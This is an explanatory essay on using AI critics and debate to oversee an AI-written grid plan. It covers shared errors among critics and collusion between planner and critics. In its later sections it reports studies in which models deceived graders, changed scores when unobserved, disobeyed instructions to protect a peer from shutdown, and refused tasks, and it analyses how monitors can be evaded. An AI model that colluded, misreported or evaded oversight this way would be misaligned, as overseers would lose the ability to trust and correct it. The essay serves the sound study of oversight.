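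Later experiments used human and AI judges to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Zhang and colleagues, whose own protocol resembles consultancy, report that in studies by Michael and colleagues (2023), Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024), judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, an opponent can point out evidence that the other side has obscured. Michael and colleagues used people as consultants and found that many of the judges' errors with consultancy happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

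That comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy. A judge who always believed a consultant with the wrong answer half the time would do no better than a coin toss, whereas many real advisers are right much more often. The comparison is still reasonable for a reviewer who fears that the planner may be lying, because the planner's general record of accuracy then offers little reassurance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the evidence more cautiously, as "some positive signs" on standard datasets, mostly from debates in which language models were the judge as well as the debaters. Those datasets have known answers, so they can't show directly how debate performs when no human knows the answer. Debate had the best score in the oversight games described above, but it was only slightly better than guessing.

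Debate also assumes that people can judge a small point correctly when it is separated from the rest of an argument. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) that tested something close to this by showing each judge only one step of an argument. The method could flag some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Reading a delay from a table is an easy last step, but a step such as "this forecast of winter demand is reasonable" would be much harder to judge alone. Two clever debaters may well end up arguing about such steps.

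### Whether rivals serve the weaker party

A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* gave another argument for debate, one that doesn't rely on complexity theory: weaker and less informed parties routinely do better when several stronger ones compete for their approval. Customers do better with competing companies than with a monopoly, and politicians treat people better when they can lose an election. Small states are treated better when more than one superpower wants their allegiance, and science with occasional refutations produces more truth than an intellectual monopoly.

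The same commenter argued that debate between a planner and a rival doesn't increase the total amount of dangerous ability, because the realistic alternative is two copies of the planner or a planner twice the size. With rivals, people have something that both systems want and can give it to whichever is more helpful, then repeat the contest with the winner's successors.

Wentworth answered that humans would have too little to offer. A very capable AI system might gain slightly from human support, but not enough to offset the disadvantage of having to avoid harming people while it fights its rivals. He expected this to hold once AI systems were around or past human level, because anyone who can easily copy a mind has large advantages in scale, coordination and learning. Another commenter added that competition between the powerful can lead them to exploit the weak more ruthlessly, and that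 the outcome depends on whether the weak can choose.

Wentworth's answer is most convincing for AI systems that can already act in the world without permission. During training, the judge's verdict changes the debaters' parameters whether or not the debaters value human support, so the judge has influence that doesn't come from bargaining. One commenter noted that people already have this kind of influence when their ratings select between a model's answers, and warned that they could later lose that influence. A government reviewing the grid plan would still have something to offer, since nobody can build the new grid until the government approves a plan.

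But competition for approval rewards whatever wins approval, whether or not it is good. The commenter's example is about companies whose products are *verifiably* better than their rivals'. If customers can't tell good medicine from bad, two companies can compete hard for them without either selling good medicine. Competition therefore helps the reviewer most on the points the reviewer can check.

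### What the reviewer still trusts

An approval reached through debate still depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If engineers consistently misread a certain kind of relay diagram, their misreading counts as the right answer in the theorems, and training will teach debaters to steer disputes towards those diagrams. The opposing debater could explain the mistake, but it would have to convince the same engineers.

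The approval also depends on training having produced debaters that play well. A proof that a winning honest strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the prover's average reward gives people a partial check on whether training has succeeded. A reward below a known threshold shows that something has gone wrong. A high reward is good evidence of success only if the estimator plays close to its best, since even a dishonest prover can get a high reward against a weak opponent.

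This check, like the soundness guarantee, concerns averages over many questions. If training reaches an equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing its strategy, the prover answers all but a small share of questions correctly. A planner that lies about one plan in a million would lose almost nothing on average. In theory, the designers can demand a smaller share of wrong answers, but going from one in ten to one in a million raises the bound on the estimator's effort ten-billion-fold. So in practice, a good average can't rule out the selective dishonesty described earlier.

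The reviewer also has to trust that the debaters oppose each other. Wentworth objects that nobody could notice the errors of AI overseers, and he applies the same objection to debaters. Prover-estimator debate weakens this objection for one type of failure. If both debaters suspect a flaw but neither can locate it, the plan is not approved and the old grid keeps running. The objection still applies in full if the debaters stop opposing each other, or if both believe the same false thing about the relays.

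In the debate over line B, for example, the engineer read one number and accepted everything that the two sides hadn't disputed, including the size of the surge and the extra 150 megawatts. The government could ask its engineers to independently check a random sample of the undisputed points. That would give both debaters a reason to challenge false claims, but only those that an engineer could recognise as false.

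## Separately trained critics and the errors they share

If both debaters hold the same false belief about the relays, neither will expose it. The government might try to avoid this by buying critics from several companies and approving the grid plan only if all of them pass it. The protection this gives depends on how often the critics miss the same flaws. Critics could collude to overlook flaws, but honest mistakes are enough to make them miss the same ones.

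### What independence means

Two critics' errors are statistically independent if learning that one critic missed a harmful plan doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. Suppose critics A and B each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the harmful plans that A misses, so both miss only 1% of all harmful plans.

Critics trained by different companies can still make the same errors, even if the companies had no contact. Both critics can fail to consider a cold evening when reviewing a plan that involves relays, because every textbook on relays leaves that case out. Using different training data doesn't guarantee different errors either, since two collections of text can have the same gap. Even critics that often disagree can share their worst errors. If most of their disagreements are about sound plans that one of them wrongly rejects,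 they may still approve the same dangerous ones.

Critics' errors can also coincide because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all harmful plans have an easy flaw, which any critic misses 2% of the time, and half have a hard one, which any critic misses 18% of the time. Each critic misses 10% overall. Even if two critics err independently on each plan, both miss 0.04% of the easy flaws and 3.24% of the hard ones, which averages 1.64%. If all flaws were equally hard to find, both would miss 1%. In general, the rate at which both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in miss rate across flaws.

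### Flaws that fool every critic

In the worst case, some flaws fool every critic. Suppose 5% of harmful plans have such a flaw, and each critic still misses 10% overall. It must then miss about 5.3% of the remaining plans. If those other misses are independent, the share of harmful plans that *n* critics all miss is

*s* + (1 − *s*) · ((*m* − *s*)/(1 − *s*))ⁿ,

where *m* is each critic's miss rate and *s* is the share of harmful plans that fool them all.

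| Number of critics | All miss, if errors are independent | All miss, if 5% of harmful plans fool every critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | one in ten billion | 5.00% |

A second critic nearly halves the miss rate, and a third barely changes it. No number of critics can bring it below 5%, because 5% of harmful plans fool every critic. Reducing this shared error helps far more than adding more critics. If it were 2%, two critics would miss only about 2.7% of harmful plans.

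A government that wrongly assumes its critics' errors are independent will also be much too confident. If one plan in ten is harmful and the critics never raise false alarms, a plan that passes three independent critics has about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. With the 5% shared error, the chance is about 0.55%, which is about 50 times as high.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers tried a similar approach decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

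Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

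Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

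Students at different universities made the same kinds of mistake. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can measure the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot one of these cases. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in different parts of the programs, could also make two programs fail on the same input.

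Voting still helped, cutting the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17. Single programs failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and groups of three failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed on only about one, an improvement of several hundred times.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose N-version programming, blamed the result on casual programming methods. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than those published for earlier experiments at his university. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, written by a method close to his, that also found evidence against independent failures. But Knight and Leveson had used one small problem, and they didn't claim the result would hold for every program.

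### Repeating the experiment with AI

AI systems have made the experiment practical to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs.

Two or more of the remaining programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes *through* all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

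Ron and colleagues then had every possible group of three programs vote. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times, which is also the number of inputs on which programs failed together within each language. Voting could remove failures that only one program had, but not failures that most of the group shared. The experiment used only one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have learned from the same discussions of it.

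A broader study found less extreme overlap. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. A vote among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Asking for an unconventional solution or step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed.

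Failures overlapped more on boundary cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On these cases, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. The true difference may be smaller, because there were about twice as many boundary tests, which makes an overlap easier to detect. Still, the relay flaw appears only in an extreme combination of weather and missing equipment, which is where a reviewer would most want critics to fail separately.

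### How similar language models' mistakes are

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, versus 13% at random.

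Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. In one case, a Google model and one from another company, Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a reviewer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

The random baseline makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. Question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so even people who had never met would agree on them more than chance predicts. The 60% figure also measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Critics that only pass or reject plans can miss a harmful one only by passing it, so the reviewer needs to know how often one critic passes the harmful plans that the other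 passed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong on 82% of questions. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

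(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A pair that matched on 91% of questions would score 0.5, since 91% is halfway between the 82% expected from independent models and 100%. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

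Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, critics will make more similar mistakes as people come to depend on them more.

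Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. The conflict may come partly from the measures. The score Nogueira and colleagues used has a lower maximum when one program fails far fewer tests than the other, so a strong model paired with a weak one will tend to look distinctive. The tasks also differ, since a program can fail in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer can. Neither result shows whether two frontier models would miss the same flaw in an electricity grid.

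### When the critic resembles the planner

Similarity also affects how AI judges mark other models' work. Goel and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which judges gave higher scores to their own output. The usual remedy is to use a different model as the judge. But when they had nine judges mark other models' answers, every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%).

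These judges had no answer key, so a judge that had a fact wrong would mark answers with the same error as correct. Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used a judge model's own answers as the key. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

Shared errors are a serious problem for plan review. A capable planner corrects the flaws it detects before submitting a plan, so the flaws that remain are mostly ones it couldn't detect. A critic built on the same model will probably miss them too. It might miss only 10% of the flaws that engineers plant in a test but far more of those the planner leaves behind.

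### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Different companies may also have trained their critics in similar ways. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for aligning AI systems and asked which of seven general problems could make each one fail.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training are three of the techniques that are cheap and fit easily into current training. Dung and Mai judge that all three are vulnerable to the same five problems. For example, all three may fail if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A company that used all three would therefore have less protection than if each technique had different weaknesses.

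The techniques least exposed to these problems have practical drawbacks. One of them, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than conventional models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to build it. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The two techniques have largely different weaknesses, though nobody has shown that they work well together. Dung and Mai base all these judgements on reasoning about the techniques, not on measured failures, and call them exploratory.

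### Unreliable parts and reliable machines

Engineers build reliable machines from unreliable parts. A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* pointed out that data storage companies do this routinely. His employer stores extra information alongside customers' data so that software can detect and repair errors. The methods work so well that each new generation of storage can use hardware with higher error rates.

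In a simple backup scheme, three drives store the numbers 4, 7 and 9, and a fourth stores their total, 20. If the drive with the 7 fails, a computer can recover the number by subtracting 4 and 9 from 20. If each drive has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that two or more fail in the same week is about 0.06%. But if a power surge destroys all four at once, the numbers can't be recovered.

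The commenter thought AI safeguards could work the same way. People would keep adding them as long as each new one caught something the others missed, and would estimate how often they failed together. Some safeguards might check inside a network for signs that it was working out how to break into computers, while others might detect unusual use of computing power. He thought the odds might become decent with hundreds of weak but varied safeguards.

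Wentworth replied that training many AI systems to detect many things wouldn't fix the problem, because their failures would be "extremely highly correlated". He argued that even without deception, a new AI system that started to think differently from the systems its checkers had learned to assess could, like the power surge, defeat all the checkers at once. He also objected that an extra safeguard lowers the risk only if it can't itself cause harm.

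Data storage engineers have a mathematical theory of errors, which can show that a code will correct any one wrong bit and detect any two wrong bits. Nobody has an equally solid theory for AI systems, and Wentworth said he would be far more optimistic about using one AI to oversee another if someone did.

The programming experiments support a position between these two. Voting gave real improvements, but they were much smaller than they would have been if the failures were independent, so the failures were partly correlated. However, those experiments used well-defined tasks, while Wentworth was talking about a system that begins to think in a new way. There is little evidence either way for that case, but his argument gives a good reason to expect more overlap in failures than the experiments found.

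### Finding critics that fail differently

Small changes are unlikely to produce critics that fail differently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to prevent the faults behind correlated failures, and Nogueira and colleagues found the same for differences in prompts. Choosing another model helps more. Choosing another method should help more still, because a language model that reads the plan and a simulator that calculates the current on every line are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if both rely on the same database of line capacities, an error in it will affect both. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers deliberately look for ways in which several parts could fail together and then change the design.

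To measure independence, engineers can give critics A and B the same 200 harmful plans. Suppose each misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 20 × 20 / 200 = 2 of the same plans. If they both miss the same 11, B has missed more than half of the plans that got past A. A third critic, C, might miss 40 plans overall but only four of the 20 that A missed. A and C together would miss 2% of the harmful plans, while A and B would miss 5.5%. C is the better partner for A even though it misses twice as many plans as B.

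This method can't establish that joint misses are very rare. To be 95% confident that two critics would both miss fewer than one in 10,000 harmful plans, engineers would need to test them on about 30,000 harmful plans without a single joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. The test plans would also have to resemble the real one, which is hard to arrange when the real plan is the first of its kind.

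Diverse critics also cost more. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as one, although language models have made each version much cheaper. That saving is largest for extra copies of one model, which are the least useful extra critics. A simulator or a critic with a different design may need its own specialists and years of work.

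Using more critics also produces more false alarms. If each of ten critics wrongly objects to 5% of sound plans, and they do so independently, at least one will object to about 40% of sound plans. The total would be lower if the critics made the same mistakes, because they would object to the same plans. Requiring a majority to object would reduce false alarms but let more harmful plans through. With three independent critics that each miss 10% of harmful plans, a majority would miss 2.8%, compared with 0.1% if any one critic could stop a plan. The government would do better to let any critic stop a plan, but require each objection to name a specific fault that engineers can test. False alarms would then take up engineers' time but needn't block good plans.

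## Collusion between the planner and its critics

Collusion occurs when AI systems that people meant to check one another instead act together against the reviewer's interest. A colluding critic might notice the cold-evening problem with the relay settings and not report it, while a critic making an honest mistake would miss the problem. The engineers get the same clean report either way, but a remedy for shared error can make collusion worse. For example, a more capable critic misses fewer flaws, yet it may also be better at working out that it would benefit from staying silent.

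### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks that checks among AI systems stop working once the systems are capable enough. His argument, in the list MIRI published and in later comments, has roughly four premises:

1. The planner and the critics each get more of what they want by cooperating than by exposing one another.
2. They can predict one another well enough to know whether the others will cooperate.
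3. Each can therefore make its cooperation depend on the others' cooperation, so none gains by breaking the deal.
4. Humans can't join the bargain, because they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems.

He concludes that twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) with different aims would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Such a group could probably behave as a single agent.

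The second and third premises explain how a critic could trust a planner that promised to reward its silence. Once the government has approved the plan, the critic has nothing left to bargain with, so the planner could break its promise. Yudkowsky replies that very capable systems could reason about each other's code and see beforehand who would keep a promise. Even without communicating, each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

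In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs molecular machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples. A second system checks the designs and has a hidden goal of making paperclips. The designer can't work out the checker's goal, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that passes its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gets more paperclips by passing a dangerous design than by reporting it. Yudkowsky also gives a version that needs no commitment, because the design contains a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two systems, and a superhuman checker can see that it will.

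If he is right, a critic whose aims differ from the planner's does not protect the government. The critic will still collude if it prefers its share of the gains to what it would get for reporting the flaw.

### Drexler's six conditions

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already argued that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt. He allows that the systems may be superintelligent and have undesirable aims, but he assumes that designers can control what information reaches each system, both in development and in use. His original list had five conditions that help collusion and five that disrupt it. Later versions, including his *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, add communication as a sixth.

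| Condition | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Possible rule for the grid review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Few systems | Many systems | A dozen critics read the relay chapter |
| Sensitivity to defectors | The deal survives if some systems report it | The deal fails unless every system joins | One fault that engineers can confirm stops the plan |
| Diversity | Similar histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims | Several companies supply critics, some rewarded only for finding faults |
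| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few limited channels | Critics report only to the engineers |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others mostly can't observe | Each critic starts without memory of earlier reviews |
| Shared knowledge | All the systems know how the arrangement works | They lack facts that matter for strategy | No critic learns which others are taking part |

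Drexler adds that designers have reasons besides preventing collusion to choose most of the conditions that disrupt it. Several different critics find more faults than a single critic does, and a fixed model without memory gives more stable results.

Adding critics can make collusion a worse bet for each of them. Suppose a critic values a successful deal at 10, an honest report at 1 and failed collusion at 0. It should stay silent only if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that all the others will too. If it expects each of nine other critics to stay silent with probability 90%, independently, the chance that they all do is about 39%, so it should stay silent. With 29 others the chance is about 5%, so it should report the flaw. But if the deal is worth 1,000, reporting becomes the better choice only when there are at least 66 others. Adding critics therefore protects the reviewer less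 when the prize is very large, such as half the universe.

The example has two stable outcomes. The critics either all report or all stay silent, depending on what they expect one another to do. Yudkowsky expects very capable systems to stay silent because they can predict one another. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep any system from being confident enough in the others' silence to risk staying silent itself.

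The chance that collusion succeeds also depends on the approval rule. If ten critics each stay silent with probability 90%, independently, all ten do so about 35% of the time. If the government needed only six of the ten to pass a plan, collusion would succeed 99.8% of the time. The difference between these rules may explain a disagreement between Drexler and a commenter who pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small to prevent coups. Drexler replied that even among humans, defectors make large conspiracies harder. A coup can succeed without the people who refuse to join, so a larger circle gives the plotters more potential recruits. In the grid review, one critic's refusal to stay silent would stop the plan.

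The fourth and sixth conditions are harder to arrange. The planner writes the plan and the critics have to read it, so its 40,000 pages are a channel from the planner to every critic. Yudkowsky's second version of the designer case relies on such a channel. Adam Jermyn, commenting on Drexler's argument, noted that powerful language models train on much of the same text and so share a lot of knowledge.

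Drexler considers the worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer from almost no information that others like them exist. He answers that they would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including rivals and adversarial judges, and would correctly recognise that collusion was risky or infeasible. This answer is less convincing than the six conditions because it assumes the point in dispute, which is whether collusion would be risky for such systems.

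### The 2022 exchange

Drexler posted the argument again in 2022. Yudkowsky replied that people were overconfident if they thought they could make twenty much smarter systems betray one another when all twenty would do better by cooperating. Drexler answered that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem" (*All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*). He had earlier cited Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that nobody had explicitly stated the case for robust collusion and that it rested on many implicit assumptions.

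Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to produce a formal proof. He granted that some possible set of twenty superintelligences includes one that would betray the others. He said the important question is which systems people can actually build with current training methods before it is too late.

Drexler claims only that *some* arrangements of AI systems can avoid collusion, so one that fails doesn't refute him. Jermyn called this an unhelpful standard, because people have to decide which approaches are most likely to work. He thought that copies of one model were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that people must weigh such considerations. He suggested that reviewers may have to treat several copies as one source of information, and that limits on communication can still stop copies from coordinating when they would need new shared knowledge to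 do so. Drexler seems right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable. But the government faces the problem Jermyn raised, because it has to judge whether the critics it has bought are honest, and it can't infer that from the existence of some honest set.

Another commenter asked why designers couldn't give some systems the aim of exposing the others. Yudkowsky replied that if people could make two systems with exactly opposite aims, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. He thought this would take far more control over a system's aims than current methods provide. A commenter objected that anyone can reverse a goal mathematically. Putting a minus sign in front of a training score is easy, and debate training in effect does this, but it reverses only what training rewards, which may differ from the aim the critic ends up with.

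The same commenter argued that AI systems with far-reaching aims are natural enemies anyway, because in the end only one can control the universe. Yudkowsky endorsed the reply that there is a third outcome, in which humans switch both systems off.

| Outcome | Value to system 1 | Value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 controls the universe | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 controls the universe | 0 | 1 |
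| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the planner and its critic each value controlling the universe at 1 and not controlling it at 0. If they defeat the humans and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. If they expose each other and humans switch both off, each gets 0. Both therefore prefer the coin toss, even though they are rivals. In a zero-sum game, losing to the other would be worth −1, so the coin toss would be worth 0 on average and neither system would have a reason to cooperate.

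The commenter also argued that humans are just another player, so one AI system might ally with people against another as readily as it would ally with that system against people, particularly if training had given it some concern for human welfare. Yudkowsky's fourth premise is meant to rule this out. He said that AI systems could cooperate because they could model each other's reasoning, and that people can't model theirs. If people could, they could bargain with a single AI system and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of several.

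That premise looks weaker for plan review than for a struggle over the universe. The government can reward a critic for finding a fault that is later confirmed, without understanding the critic's code, and the critic can check whether the government has kept such promises before. But the reward may be worth less to the critic than its share of what the planner could deliver if they colluded.

### How capable the systems must be

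Yudkowsky's designer and checker can make their bargain only if the checker can verify the designer's commitment, and he says this excludes systems of human-level intelligence. He told Drexler he could believe people might get relatively weak AI systems not to cooperate with each other, but he doubted that such systems could do anything powerful enough to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could excel at bounded tasks such as engineering design and help people build strong defences before more dangerous systems arrived.

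A planner could be far better than any engineer at setting relays and still be unable to verify a critic's commitments. Yudkowsky's bargain would then be impossible, even though humans could not check the plan. This is the most promising case for using critics. Yudkowsky would rather have one system that thinks only about its engineering problem, with an alarm that sounds if it starts to think about minds. He considers it more dangerous to build systems that look for each other's deceptions, since they have to reason about minds and deception from the start. If he is right, the government should prefer critics that calculate currents to critics that assess the planner's motives.

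Drexler's argument has no such limit, because he applies it to superintelligent systems. But it requires designers to keep the systems different from each other and to control what each one knows. Controlling their knowledge gets harder as systems get better at inferring things they haven't been told.

In the question-and-answer thread under his open agency proposal, Dalrymple agrees with Drexler that people can make collusion very unlikely, but thinks this requires careful design and a large group of systems. For an unconstrained game between two players, such as debate, he agrees with Yudkowsky and expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become superintelligent.

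Drexler's conditions help explain the difference. Two debaters are the smallest possible group, and they are often copies of the same model, each able to read everything the other writes. Either debater can break up collusion by exposing the other, but Dalrymple evidently doesn't think that is enough. He is less worried about AI systems that only suggest how a solver should search for a proof, because such suggestions are a very poor channel for coordinating. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that he has since turned towards coalitions of aligned AI systems, an approach that depends on them cooperating well.

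### Whether current models favour one another

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether models spare or favour other models at all, which is a simpler question than whether they would strike Yudkowsky's bargain. It gave eight models ordinary tasks and information about their past dealings with another model, the peer, without asking them to protect it. To keep the peer from being shut down, all eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions, including by deliberately giving wrong answers. They did so more often when the peer had been cooperative, with rates as high as 99%.

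Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes the result closest to plan review. In some cases, models assigned to grade a peer appeared to grade it accurately when they thought people were watching, and changed the scores when they thought nobody was. This behavior fits the definition of a critic that knows the truth and withholds it, and it required neither superhuman intelligence nor a bargain between the models.

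An important difference from the grid review is that the peer in the experiments faced shutdown. Rejecting the relay settings need not lead to the planner's shutdown, and the engineers could avoid telling the critic what would happen to the planner. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, which replicates the study, adds that some models, especially two Claude models, openly refused the task, sometimes because they considered the shutdown unethical. Such refusals can also interfere with oversight, but the reviewer at least knows about them.

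Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how far five models in seven settings acted as if another model's welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models from their own family than for others. The researchers call this regard *apparent*, since a model may have other reasons for helping. They also warn that it could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate. As a sign that the risk is real, they cite the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though they say it is unclear whether regard for one another drove the agents' cooperation. Related models also share errors, so the government has two reasons to buy critics from a different company than the planner's.

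Telling models that they are similar to another player can also encourage them to cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a score for their similarity to the other player in games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The scores could lead models to cooperate, although models differed greatly in how they responded. When models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated themselves as highly similar. Engineers could therefore withhold the planner's identity and written reasoning from the critics. The critics would then lack some useful explanation, and they might still notice similarities to themselves in the plan.

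Drexler presents his conditions as ways to make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI, but some agents don't behave selfishly. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports cases documented by METR in which agents helped the group by giving up their own chance of completing a task. A reward for reporting faults might not tempt a critic that behaves this way. Limits on communication could still make it harder for the critic to know what would help the others.

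Warning agents about monitoring doesn't seem to reduce collusion much. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that in a market setting, such warnings generally reduced collusion only slightly, and in one case collusion increased. All these results come from artificial situations, and a model that gives a false report in one may not be pursuing a hidden plan. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents admit to accepting a means of colluding, cautions that a false denial doesn't show that the agent had hidden intent or could evade a real monitor.

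Other evidence suggests that models don't always side with one another. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave several agents access to one computer system and told them to rewrite the same program in different languages. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Within four hours of noticing one another, they concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and began to fight.

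That gives some support to Drexler's view that opposing roles can prevent cooperation, even when fighting can't get every system what it wants. But the agents were competing over the same files, whereas a critic loses from the planner's success only if its designers set it up that way. Hostility also wouldn't make the critic honest, since a critic determined to defeat the planner might invent faults in the relay settings.

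## Whether narrow evaluation tasks give critics less reason to mislead

A government can also try to make each critic honest separately, by giving it a task so narrow that it would gain nothing by lying. A critic that only calculates whether one power line overheats at a given load may have no information about the planner, and so no reason to protect it. If this works, relying on such a critic's honesty is safer than relying on the planner's.

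### Six ways to narrow a task

A task can be narrow in one respect and broad in another.

| Limit | Example in the grid review | What the critic can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One question | The critic judges one substation | Answer that question falsely |
| One correct answer | It gives the current on a line under stated conditions | Give a wrong figure that nobody checks |
| No memory | A fresh copy handles each question | Mislead in the same way every time |
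| Limited knowledge of the situation | It sees line data but not who wrote the plan or why | Miss flaws that depend on the withheld facts |
| Short output | It reports "pass" or "fail" | Pass a dangerous plan |
| No stake in what happens next | Its reward doesn't depend on the government's decision | Pursue an aim it acquired in training |

The task of giving a one-word verdict on all 40,000 pages has a short output but is broad in almost every other way. A short output leaves less room for manipulation, but it omits the evidence that engineers could check.

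Some limits are easy to undo by accident. *Role Architectures* recommends treating each task as an independent trial, with fixed parameters and no long-term memory, but warns that people might store a system's outputs at web addresses that the same system can later read. A project archive could also serve as long-term memory if new copies of a critic read the reports of earlier ones.

It is also hard to remove every stake a critic has in its evaluations. *Role Architectures* points out that people keep and spread systems whose results appeal to them, so such systems become more common even if none of them plans anything. If the government renews contracts only for critics whose reports it likes, it will end up with critics that write such reports.

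### Bounded tasks and neutral advice

A critic may mislead because training rewarded it for misleading, or because misleading serves a goal it has acquired. Narrowing the task addresses the first cause more directly than the second.

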